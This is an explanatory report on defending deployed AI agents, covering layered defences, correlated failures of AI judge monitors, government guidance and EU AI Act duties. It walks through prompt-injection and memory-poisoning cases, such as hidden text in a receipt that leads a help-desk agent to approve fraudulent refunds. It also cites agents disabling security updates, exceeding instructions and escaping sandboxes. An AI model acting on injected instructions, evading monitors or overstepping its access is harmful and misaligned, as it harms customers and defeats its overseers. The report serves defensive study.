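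Another weakness in the grading is that GPT-4o-mini both served as the judge inside Verify and graded the final results. If it misclassifies a harmful action as harmless, it can let the action through and then mark the run as safe. The tools were simulated, and no attacker adapted to the defences. Some attacks used obviously suspicious addresses, such as admin@exfiltrate.com, which a real attacker would presumably avoid.

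### Are the four layers necessary and sufficient?

Lin and colleagues claim that their four layers are both necessary and sufficient to cover an agent's lifecycle. They argue that the layers are sufficient because an agent's run has four phases and one layer guards each. They consider all four necessary because each provides something the others can't: clean input, safe decisions, limited privileges or recovery.

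Guarding every phase is a reasonable aim, but attacks can still get through a guarded phase, as the 30% in the table shows. The design also does not meet its own definition of sufficiency, because the main defence against corrupted memory, one of the six threats Lin and colleagues list, is a separate protected store outside the four layers. Memory attacks were also among the hardest to stop. In the harness that stores skills, SafeHarness agents still behaved unsafely in about 56% of the runs with an invented conversation.

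The four phases also leave out everything before the run begins. A skill or plug-in that was malicious when someone installed it would enter the registry with a valid signature, because Constrain checks only whether a tool's description has changed since installation.

Lin and colleagues did not remove the layers one at a time and measure the difference, so the gains could come from all four layers or mostly from one. Their argument that every layer is necessary is also weaker than they claim. They justify Constrain partly on the grounds that Verify may make mistakes, which is a good reason for a backup but doesn't show that every agent needs both. If the retailer's agent could open only the current customer's orders and reply only to that customer, the thief would have got nothing even without Inform. Similarly, an agent that only looks things up has little to roll back.

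### AgentWard's five layers

*AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) starts earlier, when the agent loads its software. Its prototype is a plug-in for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps a long-term memory, runs commands on its user's machine, and can add skills written by other users. A skill is a package of instructions and files for a particular kind of task.

1. Foundation Scan inspects skills, plug-ins, settings and permissions before the agent starts reasoning. It should inspect skills again whenever somebody changes them.
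2. Input Sanitization checks incoming material, such as web pages and tool results. It can label it, quarantine it or rewrite it.
3. Cognition Protection checks what the agent is about to save. It can approve a memory, reject it or keep it only for the current session.
4. Decision Alignment compares the agent's plan with what the user asked for, and can block the plan or require approval.
5. Execution Control enforces limits on commands, files and network traffic at the moment of action.

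The layers share a record of warnings. In one demonstration, a user installs a skill that looks harmless but hides instructions to steal credentials. Foundation Scan finds that the skill's contents do not match its description, but records only a warning because the evidence is too weak to justify blocking the skill. When a routine programming task drifts towards reading a sensitive file, Decision Alignment weighs that warning alongside the plan and the user's request. Execution Control then tightens the tool permissions and blocks the attempt.

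In the other demonstration, malicious instructions on a web page pass the input check and direct the agent to save them to its memory files. Cognition Protection blocks the save. Otherwise, the agent could have retrieved the instructions in a later conversation and run a loop of commands that overloads a service. Execution Control is meant to stop those commands if the instructions do reach memory.

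Zhang and colleagues demonstrated AgentWard but reported no rates of attack success or task completion, no measurements of overhead and no tests with layers removed. The prototype is also narrower than the design. For example, the design for Execution Control includes undoing changes and monitoring network traffic, while the prototype looks for patterns typical of dangerous commands.

AgentWard's separate memory layer is still an improvement in principle. ETSI's standard made nobody responsible for reviewing what an agent remembers, whereas AgentWard would have checked the false note about photos of damage before the retailer's agent saved it. But the note contains no suspicious command and reads like an ordinary business exception, so the check would need access to the shop's policy on photos to recognise it as false.

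### When layers miss the same attacks

Safety engineers sometimes compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this comparison to AI. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up, so the combined strength of the layers depends on how often that happens.

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks pass all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Independence means that an attack that passes one layer is no more likely than any other attack to pass the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this multiplication as the basic argument for layering and notes that it requires independence.

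Now suppose two of the layers use similar models to judge whether an action looks safe. An attack that gets past one will often get past the other. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that the first one missed, and the third is still independent, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5% of attacks get through. If the second misses everything the first missed, the figure is 1%, the same as if the second layer did not exist. Out of 10,000 malicious emails, about 10 would succeed with three independent layers, 50 with partial overlap and 100 with complete overlap.

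Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automated checks on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, so each judge missed about half of what the other did. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Pairing a judge with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and a judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

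Improving one layer does not always improve the whole stack. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule layer missed a fifth fewer actions, but the new rules caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had let through. A deployer who compares security products by their individual scores could easily pay for a better layer that doesn't make the stack any safer.

The 1.3% figure may not hold for real attacks, because nobody in the experiment adapted to the defences. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. On an unfamiliar set of actions involving cloud systems and software deployment, the original rules missed 53%. On another team's collection of risky scripts, rules and judges missed the same scripts more often than they would if their errors were independent, though less often than two judges did. Yang concludes that the main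 results showed no detectable correlation between the errors of rules and judges, which does not prove that they are independent.

The results also depend on whether dangerous actions that a judge refers to a person count as caught. One judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referrals count, but 9.8% if they don't. The stricter count seems wiser, because Anthropic's hired testers rarely refused a dangerous command.

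In parts of SafeHarness, a later check cannot catch what an earlier one missed, so their miss rates do not multiply. Unless someone switches on an optional mode, the model that rewrites suspicious text sees only passages that the phrase search has flagged. The judge in Verify normally sees only calls to which the rules give a middling score. Limiting the later checks in this way saves money. The feedback between layers has the same weakness. It helps against an attack that sets off an early alarm, but an attack that gets past Inform unnoticed faces Verify at its least strict.

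AgentWard anticipates part of this problem by using different kinds of defence in different layers to avoid shared weaknesses. A later layer can also reject what an earlier layer approved. AgentWard recommends fixed rules at start-up and execution, and checks that interpret meaning in between. Yang's results support that combination, but nobody has measured how often AgentWard's layers fail together.

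Yang also found no measurement of how errors at one checkpoint relate to errors at another in three other designs: FIDES, which tracks data from untrusted sources and applies fixed policies to it; Progent, which restricts which tools an agent may call and with what inputs; and Parallax, which separates the part of an agent that deliberates from the part that acts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), which also arranges defences by stage, warns designers not to treat one layer as a substitute for another. That is sensible, but a buyer can't tell from it how much protection a further layer adds. In November, *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still called it a key unanswered question whether the layers fail independently enough.

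### What researchers have studied

AgentWard's memory layer is meant to stop attacks that would resurface in a later conversation, but most research concentrates on attacks that unfold within one session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses a scheme called the Layered Attack Surface Model to sort 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and by the time between an attack being planted and causing harm. Some papers fall into more than one category, so the category counts add up to 144.

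| Layer | Immediate | Within a session | Across sessions | Drift or hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Reasoning and planning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool use | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Outside software and suppliers | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The last column covers agents whose behaviour gradually changes, and models with a flaw planted in training that stays dormant until something triggers it. Almost three-quarters of the entries concern attacks that cause harm immediately or within a session. The bottom three layers at the two slowest timescales make up about a fifth of the table but contain only 9 of the 144 entries, or 6%.

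Chu gives a hypothetical example of a slow attack that could easily happen to the retailer. A customer sends a help-desk agent a receipt with tiny text telling it to approve the customer's future refunds above $500 without checks. The agent handles the request normally and saves the instruction. Six weeks later, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs of the two conversations show a routine request and a routine refund, so somebody would have to compare them to find the attack.

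SafeHarness's rollback would probably not help after six weeks, because its copies are meant for undoing recent steps. Its tests with invented conversations took place within a run, so they do not show how it would handle this attack. None of the ten security benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that last beyond one session, and researchers can hardly show progress against slow attacks until somebody builds one that does.

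The survey's broad pattern is more reliable than its exact numbers. Chu classified all the papers alone, and the search largely excluded industry reports and conference talks, which may contain some of the missing work. The survey also does not measure severity, though Chu describes the neglected threats as the most severe. In one place it lists seven combinations of layer and timescale that have no published defence, but in another it lists only four, so it does not reliably show which combinations lack one.

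Chu also argues that a defence that examines only one layer cannot detect an attack whose malicious content lies entirely in another. This is true almost by definition, since a filter on users' messages, for example, will not find an instruction in a tool's description. But a defence can prevent harm without detecting malicious content. A cap on lookups limits a leak whether the instruction came from an email, a saved note or a flaw in the model. This fits Anthropic's argument that the environment determines how much damage follows.

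### Who would install these defences

The two design papers mostly do not specify who would do the work. Zhang and colleagues address "agent builders" and suggest that these builders map responsibilities to the five layers, but do not provide a mapping. Lin and colleagues let operators adjust SafeHarness's sensitivity but do not say who should install it.

With OpenClaw, one person might choose the skills, install AgentWard and own the machine. The retailer depends on other companies for much of its agent, so the work would probably divide like this:

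| Defence | Who could install it | What they would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Scan at start-up | Platform company | Notice from the connector company of changes |
| Input filter | Platform company | Samples of the retailer's ordinary email |
| Limited-use tokens | Platform company | The retailer's view of how many lookups an email justifies |
| Check on each action | Platform company | The retailer's rules on refunds and data |
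| Memory check | Platform company | Someone at the retailer who can spot a false note |
| Rollback of the agent's memory | Platform company | The retailer's estimate of when the trouble began |
| Rollback of customer records | Connector company | A request from the retailer saying what to undo |

Most of the work falls to the platform company, because most of these defences have to run inside the harness. But the platform company doesn't know what the agent should be doing, and the retailer, which does know, usually can't add code to a harness it rents. The platform company could let customers set limits for each tool and supply their own list of forbidden actions. This would help the retailer because SafeHarness's default of fifty uses per tool may be sensible for a coding agent, but it is ten times what the retailer's agent needs to answer one email.

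Reviewing changed tool descriptions is another job that nobody clearly owns. SafeHarness blocks any tool whose description has changed, including after a legitimate update. Someone then has to read and approve the new description, or the retailer's agent stops working. The platform company could do this for every connector it offers, but only the retailer can judge whether the changed tool still suits its agent.

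Chu's survey comes closer to assigning responsibility. Its "operator", roughly the business that configures and runs an agent, controls which tools the agent may use, which outside suppliers it connects to and what it logs. Chu points out that the operator pays for the defences, while much of the harm from neglecting them falls on other people. In the retailer's leak, those people are the two hundred customers. Chu suggests that regulation may be needed to correct this imbalance.

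The retailer already writes the agent's standing instructions, so it can add the safety instructions tested in the SafeHarness experiment without waiting for a regulator or its platform company. These were the cheapest defence in the experiment and produced half of the improvement.

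## Guidance from governments: the Five Eyes agencies, Singapore and NIST

In 2026, governments published several sets of advice on securing agents, all of it voluntary. Advice from security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) was for organisations that build or run agents, while Singapore's was for organisations that deploy them. NIST spent much of the year gathering views, then joined two other US agencies in October to advise on agents that exceed their instructions.

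### Five kinds of risk

Six agencies wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One of them, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs | A calendar bot can read everybody's meetings |
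| Design and configuration | Somebody sets the system up badly | Software checks a permission at start-up and never again |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way nobody wanted | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A failure spreads between connected parts | One agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment and each keeps only part of the record |

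The behaviour category covers agents that an attacker has tricked and agents that go wrong without any attacker. Anthropic had complained to NIST in March that official guidance overlooked the second kind, so the agencies' guidance addresses a gap in the documents Anthropic criticised.

The agencies want organisations to handle agent security within their existing cybersecurity programmes rather than as a separate discipline. That makes sense for a bank or a power company, which already has people who manage access and respond to incidents, but a furniture shop may have no such programme.

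### A procurement agent with too much access

The agencies' example of a privilege risk is an agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Other agents gradually start relying on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the first agent's workflow and uses it to send that agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments for the attacker because it has the authority to do both. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

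This is the "confused deputy" problem that David C described. It also fits most of the agencies' other categories. The outdated permissions are a design fault, the compromised tool is a structural weakness, and the misleading logs are an accountability problem. So the categories seem more useful as a checklist before launch than for sorting incidents afterwards.

Several of the agencies' recommendations would make this attack harder, though each has a limit:

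| Step in the attack | Recommended defence | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives broad access | Minimum privileges, with credentials that expire when the job ends | The finance system has to offer narrow permissions |
| Nobody reviews the access | A new check of identity and authority for every request | The requests come from the genuine agent |
| An attacker takes over a tool | A list of approved tools and versions, verified regularly | A supplier can change a hosted tool between checks |
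| The agent approves a payment | A person's approval for high-impact actions | People tend to approve what they are shown |
| The logs look normal | Separate monitoring that compares the agent's reports with system logs | The two may agree, because the agent really did make the payment |

Splitting the job between agents would probably help most. The agencies suggest separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes between them. Here, one agent could read vendors' messages and contracts, while another could pay only invoices that match a signed contract. An attacker who fooled the first agent would still need a matching contract, which the first agent could not change.

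Other recommendations would add less protection than they appear to. The agencies want agents to prove their identity to one another cryptographically. This keeps out impostors, but the procurement agent would pass the check because its identity is real. The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. Yang's AI judges often missed the same dangerous actions, so a second agent's approval may protect much less than an independent check.

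### Developers, vendors and operators

The agencies group their recommendations into four stages and name the main audience for each. They appear to use "operator" for the whole organisation that runs an agent, not just the employees who monitor it.

| Stage | Main audience | Some of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity, and build in points where a person can interrupt it |
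| Development | Developers and vendors | Test in a sandbox, make rollback possible, and log tool use in a form people can read |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Widen access in phases, and have the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor continuously, and require approval for high-impact actions |

Only developers have a stage where the agencies' advice is for them alone. The advice on development is for both developers and vendors, and the rest of the advice for vendors is also for operators. In the retailer's case, the platform company is a vendor and the retailer is an operator, so both should monitor the agent, but the agencies do not divide the work between them.

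They do tell organisations to "clearly assign responsibility and accountability" for an agent's errors, and to define legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies. This is useful inside a company, but the retailer's policy does not bind the connector company, so the retailer has to put anything it needs from its suppliers into a contract.

The agencies partly make up for this with notes on how each audience can use the others' advice. Operators can consult the design and development sections when they choose an agent, which gives the retailer a list of questions for its suppliers. Developers "may want to" read the deployment and operation sections to make sure their products can support those practices. The advice to developers should have been worded more strongly, because the retailer depends so much on what its connector allows.

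Most operators cannot follow some of the advice. The agencies want them to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, but a retailer that rents a model sees only what the provider and the platform company choose to show. The agencies acknowledge that tools may act outside the area an operator can monitor, and that an agent's long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive logs. The agencies also want each agent to prove that it is running unmodified code, a feature the retailer could request but not build.

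### Starting with low-risk tasks

The agencies' most cautious advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In their conclusion, they give the milder advice to start with low-risk tasks and expand in stages. Taken strictly, the more cautious advice would rule out the retailer's agent, which handles personal data and pays refunds. But much of the document covers approvals for high-impact actions, and these approvals would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. The most sensible reading is probably that organisations should keep agents to low-risk tasks for now and need evidence before going further.

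They also suggest asking whether the task needs an agent. Reducing or dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. For example, if most people who email the retailer want to know when a delivery will arrive, an order-tracking page could show them without a model that reads strangers' messages.

If the retailer still wants the agent, it might expand the agent's work like this:

1. The agent drafts replies from the shop's published policies, and a clerk sends them.
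2. It can also look up the orders of the customer who wrote.
3. It sends routine replies itself.
4. It pays refunds below $20.

The agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The third step may be a bigger jump than the fourth, because a clerk can throw away a bad draft but nobody can recall a sent email. From the third step on, the agent can send private data out without going through a person, which completes the combination that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. A few wrongly paid $20 refunds would cost the shop less than the loss of two hundred customer records. The third step is much safer if ordinary code lets the agent read only the current customer's orders and send email only to that customer's address.

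The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's access and when to reduce it. From a quiet month at the first step, the retailer would learn how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, but little about how it handles attacks, because a thief has little reason to attack an agent that only drafts replies. Simulated attacks, which the agencies also recommend, are better evidence of how it handles real ones. The retailer should repeat them whenever the model changes.

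### Singapore's framework

Singapore had published its guidance more than three months earlier. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework on 22 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed it from Singapore's earlier AI guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (Version 1.0)* lists the January text as adopted.

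Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls and processes, and enabling end-user responsibility.

Bounding the risk means deciding, before an agent starts work, what it may do. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes this as setting limits on the agent's powers. The retailer could decide that its agent may pay small refunds but never change bank details, and may open only the current customer's orders. Deciding this early helps because the retailer can still turn down a connector that comes with a single key to every record.

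Inside a company, people must be "meaningfully" accountable at critical points in the agent's work. Computer Weekly reports that the framework is also meant to address automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A clerk whose name is on every refund is accountable on paper, but may approve requests as readily as Anthropic's hired testers did. The retailer could test its own clerks by occasionally slipping a false refund request into the queue.

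Among the companies involved, the framework places most of the responsibility on the one that deploys the agent. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework applies whether an organisation builds its own agents or uses someone else's. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they bought.

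This resembles the Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner and has the same weakness of not giving deployers access to a supplier's logs or a say in how a connector works.

The framework says organisations should promote responsible use through transparency and training, while the Five Eyes agencies say little about end users beyond improving an organisation's understanding of AI. The retailer can train the clerks who work with the agent to question its proposals. Transparency means telling customers that an agent will read their emails, but customers who know this can do little to make the agent safer. It is therefore reasonable to hold the clerks responsible for how they use the agent, but not the two hundred customers whose records leaked.

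### NIST's questions

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) was open for comments from 8 January to 9 March. It covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, but not ordinary chatbots or the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's account of its four layers was one of the replies.

NIST names three kinds of risk: attacks on a model through its training data or the material it reads, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still do harm. It also asks which controls work at the level of the model, the agent system and human oversight, and how people can constrain, monitor and undo what agents do.

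In a question close to the retailer's problem, NIST asks what documentation the developers of models and other components could give to the companies that build on them, and which disclosures might help attackers. For example, a description of exactly which requests get past a model's defences would be useful to both the retailer and a thief.

But NIST did not include this question among the nine it asked respondents with limited time to prioritise. It also left out those about systems of several agents, updates over an agent's lifecycle, and an agent's dealings with people other than its users. The priorities are understandable, because NIST first needed to know what the threats were and which controls worked, but they may have encouraged smaller companies to skip the questions about what they need from their suppliers.

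The request imposed no obligations. The answers will inform voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. NIST followed the request with an agent standards initiative in February. NIST's work also includes control overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system, so the agent overlays could give deployers something closer to a checklist.

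### When an agent exceeds its instructions

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), finished guidance on a narrower subject. It is labelled Version 1.0 and sets out ten voluntary practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used to test AI models.

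The three agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST wrote "AI" in January, but their definition of an SI agent repeats the earlier definition of an AI agent system almost word for word. The retailer's support agent would meet that definition. The intended readers are different, though. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and they "may also apply" to deployers of such agents.

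The document introduces the term "SI control incident" for a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, and the incident need not harm anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

This covers much of what Anthropic had found missing. For example, the agent that worked out employees' salaries arguably defeated an implicit policy. Anthropic had objected to the phrase "without lawful authority", but that phrase is in only half of NIST's older definition of an incident. The other half covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies. The new term is still clearer for agents, because it describes the AI system as the source of the problem rather than the target.

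The agencies would not count the retailer's leak as a control incident, because they treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed by the attacker. This distinction is sensible for research into why agents misbehave but awkward in an emergency. When two hundred records start leaking, the retailer may not know whether a hidden paragraph or the model's own mistake caused it, and it needs to cancel the connector's key in either case.

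The ten practices fall into five stages:

- **Prepare:** set up technical controls, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works.
- **Respond:** collect and analyse evidence, and shut down undesired activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

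Some of the technical controls are familiar, such as least privilege and a strict list of permitted network destinations. Others follow from the agencies' advice to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in an organisation's security. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and restrictions on any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The retailer has no weights to copy, but it should allow for the possibility that its agent will exploit an overly broad key even when nobody is attacking.

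The agencies also want organisations to decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and to have software enforce those decisions automatically. This is more realistic than CoSAI's table of interventions, which relies mostly on people.

The document also recommends that organisations score the severity of incidents, run drills and work with independent evaluators. But it lists severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each organisation has to create its own scale, and two companies involved in the same incident could disagree about whether it was serious.

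### Who looks after the victims?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". However, the guidance does include a practice on coordinating with affected parties, and it tells organisations to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

However, these duties fall on whoever runs the agent, and the document is not written for the companies an agent might harm. If an AI company's test agent escaped its sandbox and got into the retailer's customer database, the reporting channel would help only if the retailer noticed the intrusion and worked out whose agent it was. The AI company might not have a channel, since the practices are voluntary. The criticism therefore seems fair as a description of who the guidance is for, though the practices would help victims if AI companies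 followed them.

NIST acknowledges that the division of work is unsettled. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The areas it lists for future work include updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

### What a deployer can do alone

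The three sets of guidance ask deployers for many of the same things. For the retailer, the work divides roughly like this:

| Task | What the retailer can do alone | What it needs from suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Start with low-risk work | Choose the tasks and the order in which to add them | A way to switch off functions it isn't using |
| Limit access | Decide which records each task requires | Permissions that narrow, and keys that expire |
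| Keep people in control | Decide what needs approval, and train the clerks | A harness that holds an action until someone approves it |
| Monitor the agent | Recognise a suspicious recipient or refund | Readable logs of every tool call |
| Respond to an incident | Write a plan and rehearse it | A working stop control, rollback and preserved evidence |
| Inform people | Tell customers about the agent and how to report a problem | Prompt notice when something goes wrong at a supplier |

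The retailer can make most of the decisions by itself but needs its suppliers to carry many of them out. It has the most influence before it signs a contract. It could ask the connector company to demonstrate a lookup that returns only one customer's orders, and the platform company to demonstrate stopping a running agent. The retailer would learn more from either demonstration than from a supplier's statement that it follows government guidance.

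A small shop may not find a supplier that will do this at a price it can afford. It can still follow the Five Eyes agencies' advice about low-risk tasks and have the agent draft replies from published policies for a clerk to send. The agent then needs no connector to the customer records.

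## Legal duties: European Union law, North American rules and a proposal from Microsoft

Unlike voluntary guidance, laws carry penalties for companies that ignore them. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among the companies behind an AI system, and two other EU laws cover software security and compensation for defective products. A Canadian tribunal and the California legislature have both rejected the excuse that an AI acted on its own. Microsoft wants the US Congress to go further, and in December 2026 it proposed specific duties covering AI agents.

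### How the AI Act divides duties

The AI Act has no separate set of rules for agents. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and then supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act treats general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them.

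| Party | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for companies that build on it; for the most powerful models, also assess serious risks and secure the model | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Design it securely, build in human oversight, assess it before release and correct faults | December 2027 or August 2028 |
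| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee it, monitor it and report incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Supplier of a part of a high-risk system | Agree in writing on the help its provider will get | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's general start date did not change, and according to ComplexDiscovery, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, still gained its full enforcement role in August 2026.

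The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its list of attacks, which activemind.legal reproduces, includes poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but not prompt injection by name. A hidden instruction in an email still seems to be covered, because the system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use or outputs. It is less clear how much resistance is appropriate when no model is immune. The EU AI Act leaves such details largely to standards, which are late.

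The Act requires adequate protection for the most powerful general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. This helps prevent theft of the model or tampering with it, but would not by itself have stopped the retailer's poisoned email. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

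The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who can see that an agent is making mistakes but may not stop it would not have enough authority. However, the deployer carries out the oversight measures that the provider indicates, so even a well-trained clerk can do little if the provider has built only an approve button.

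A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must stop using it and notify both the provider and the authorities. It can do this without anyone's help, but keeping logs is harder. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". According to *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider's duty to keep logs has the same limit. If a third company hosts the agent and holds the logs, neither duty clearly covers those logs.

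Many deployers do not realise how much of the work of complying with the EU AI Act is theirs. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who prepares companies for the Act describes clients who read the long list of provider duties and conclude that compliance is the vendor's job.

### An agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose the furniture retailer opens a warehouse in Rotterdam and gets 300 applications for ten driving jobs. It already pays for a general-purpose office agent that staff use to draft documents and search email. In December 2026, the personnel manager connects the agent to the applications mailbox, asks it to rank the applicants, and plans to interview the top thirty. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace* explains that the Act can apply directly to foreign companies that use AI to assess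 candidates in the EU, so little would change if the retailer's head office were in Ohio.

In *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted*, the law firm Ropes & Gray says it thinks general tools used around hiring are generally not high-risk, but warns that the answer is not always clear-cut. Using an office tool to draft the retailer's job advert would probably not be high-risk.

Ranking the applicants would probably be classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* lists automated job matching and ranking tools among its high-risk examples. The Act makes exceptions for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the Commission says an employment agency's ranking system does not qualify because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The manager's interviews do not change this. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under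 the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not alter the classification.

The retailer may also have become the system's provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* gives three ways this can happen to a deployer:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

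Whether the retailer has changed the agent's purpose depends on how the vendor described it, because the Act takes a system's intended purpose from its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the vendor advertises the agent for screening applicants, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and the retailer is only a deployer. If the vendor mentions only documents and email, the retailer has probably changed the purpose and so become a provider, even though it has not altered the code.

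A provider must assess a high-risk system before using it, declare that it conforms to the Act, add the CE mark, and register the system. A company would struggle to do this for an agent whose workings it has never seen, so the Act requires the original provider to help. Under the European Union's amendment, this help includes providing technical documentation, describing the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and giving access for testing.

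But the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the retailer with all the provider's duties and no right to the vendor's help. This is fair to the vendor, which should not have to support a use it has forbidden, but it gives the retailer a good reason not to rank applicants with that agent.

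### Written terms with suppliers

A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower caps for smaller companies.

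This rule comes closer than most of the voluntary frameworks to giving the party with a duty the means to carry it out. Its list of supplies includes tools, services and components, so it also clearly covers the connector company, which fitted none of CoSAI's roles well. If the retailer's hiring agent used a connector, the retailer could insist on terms about logs and narrower permissions.

The rule has large gaps, though. It probably does not cover the retailer's support agent, because answering complaints is unlikely to count as a high-risk use. It also exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, unless those components are general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

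It is also unclear how the rule fits with the vendor's right to opt out. A vendor that forbids high-risk uses does not have to help a customer that becomes a provider. Read literally, though, the rule still requires that vendor to sign an agreement, because the vendor supplies an AI system that is used in a high-risk system. The vendor would presumably reply that nobody can make it agree to a use it has banned.

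### What the hiring agent must comply with now

Most of these duties are still a year away, but the retailer does have some already:

| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not use AI to infer applicants' emotions, with narrow exceptions | Retailer | In force |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Retailer and vendor | In force, in a softer form since July |
| Design the agent to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | System provider | In force |
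| Follow data protection law, including its limits on fully automated decisions | Retailer | In force |
| Assess and register the ranking system | System provider | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Protect it against attacks | System provider | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Assign trained people to oversee it | Deployer | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
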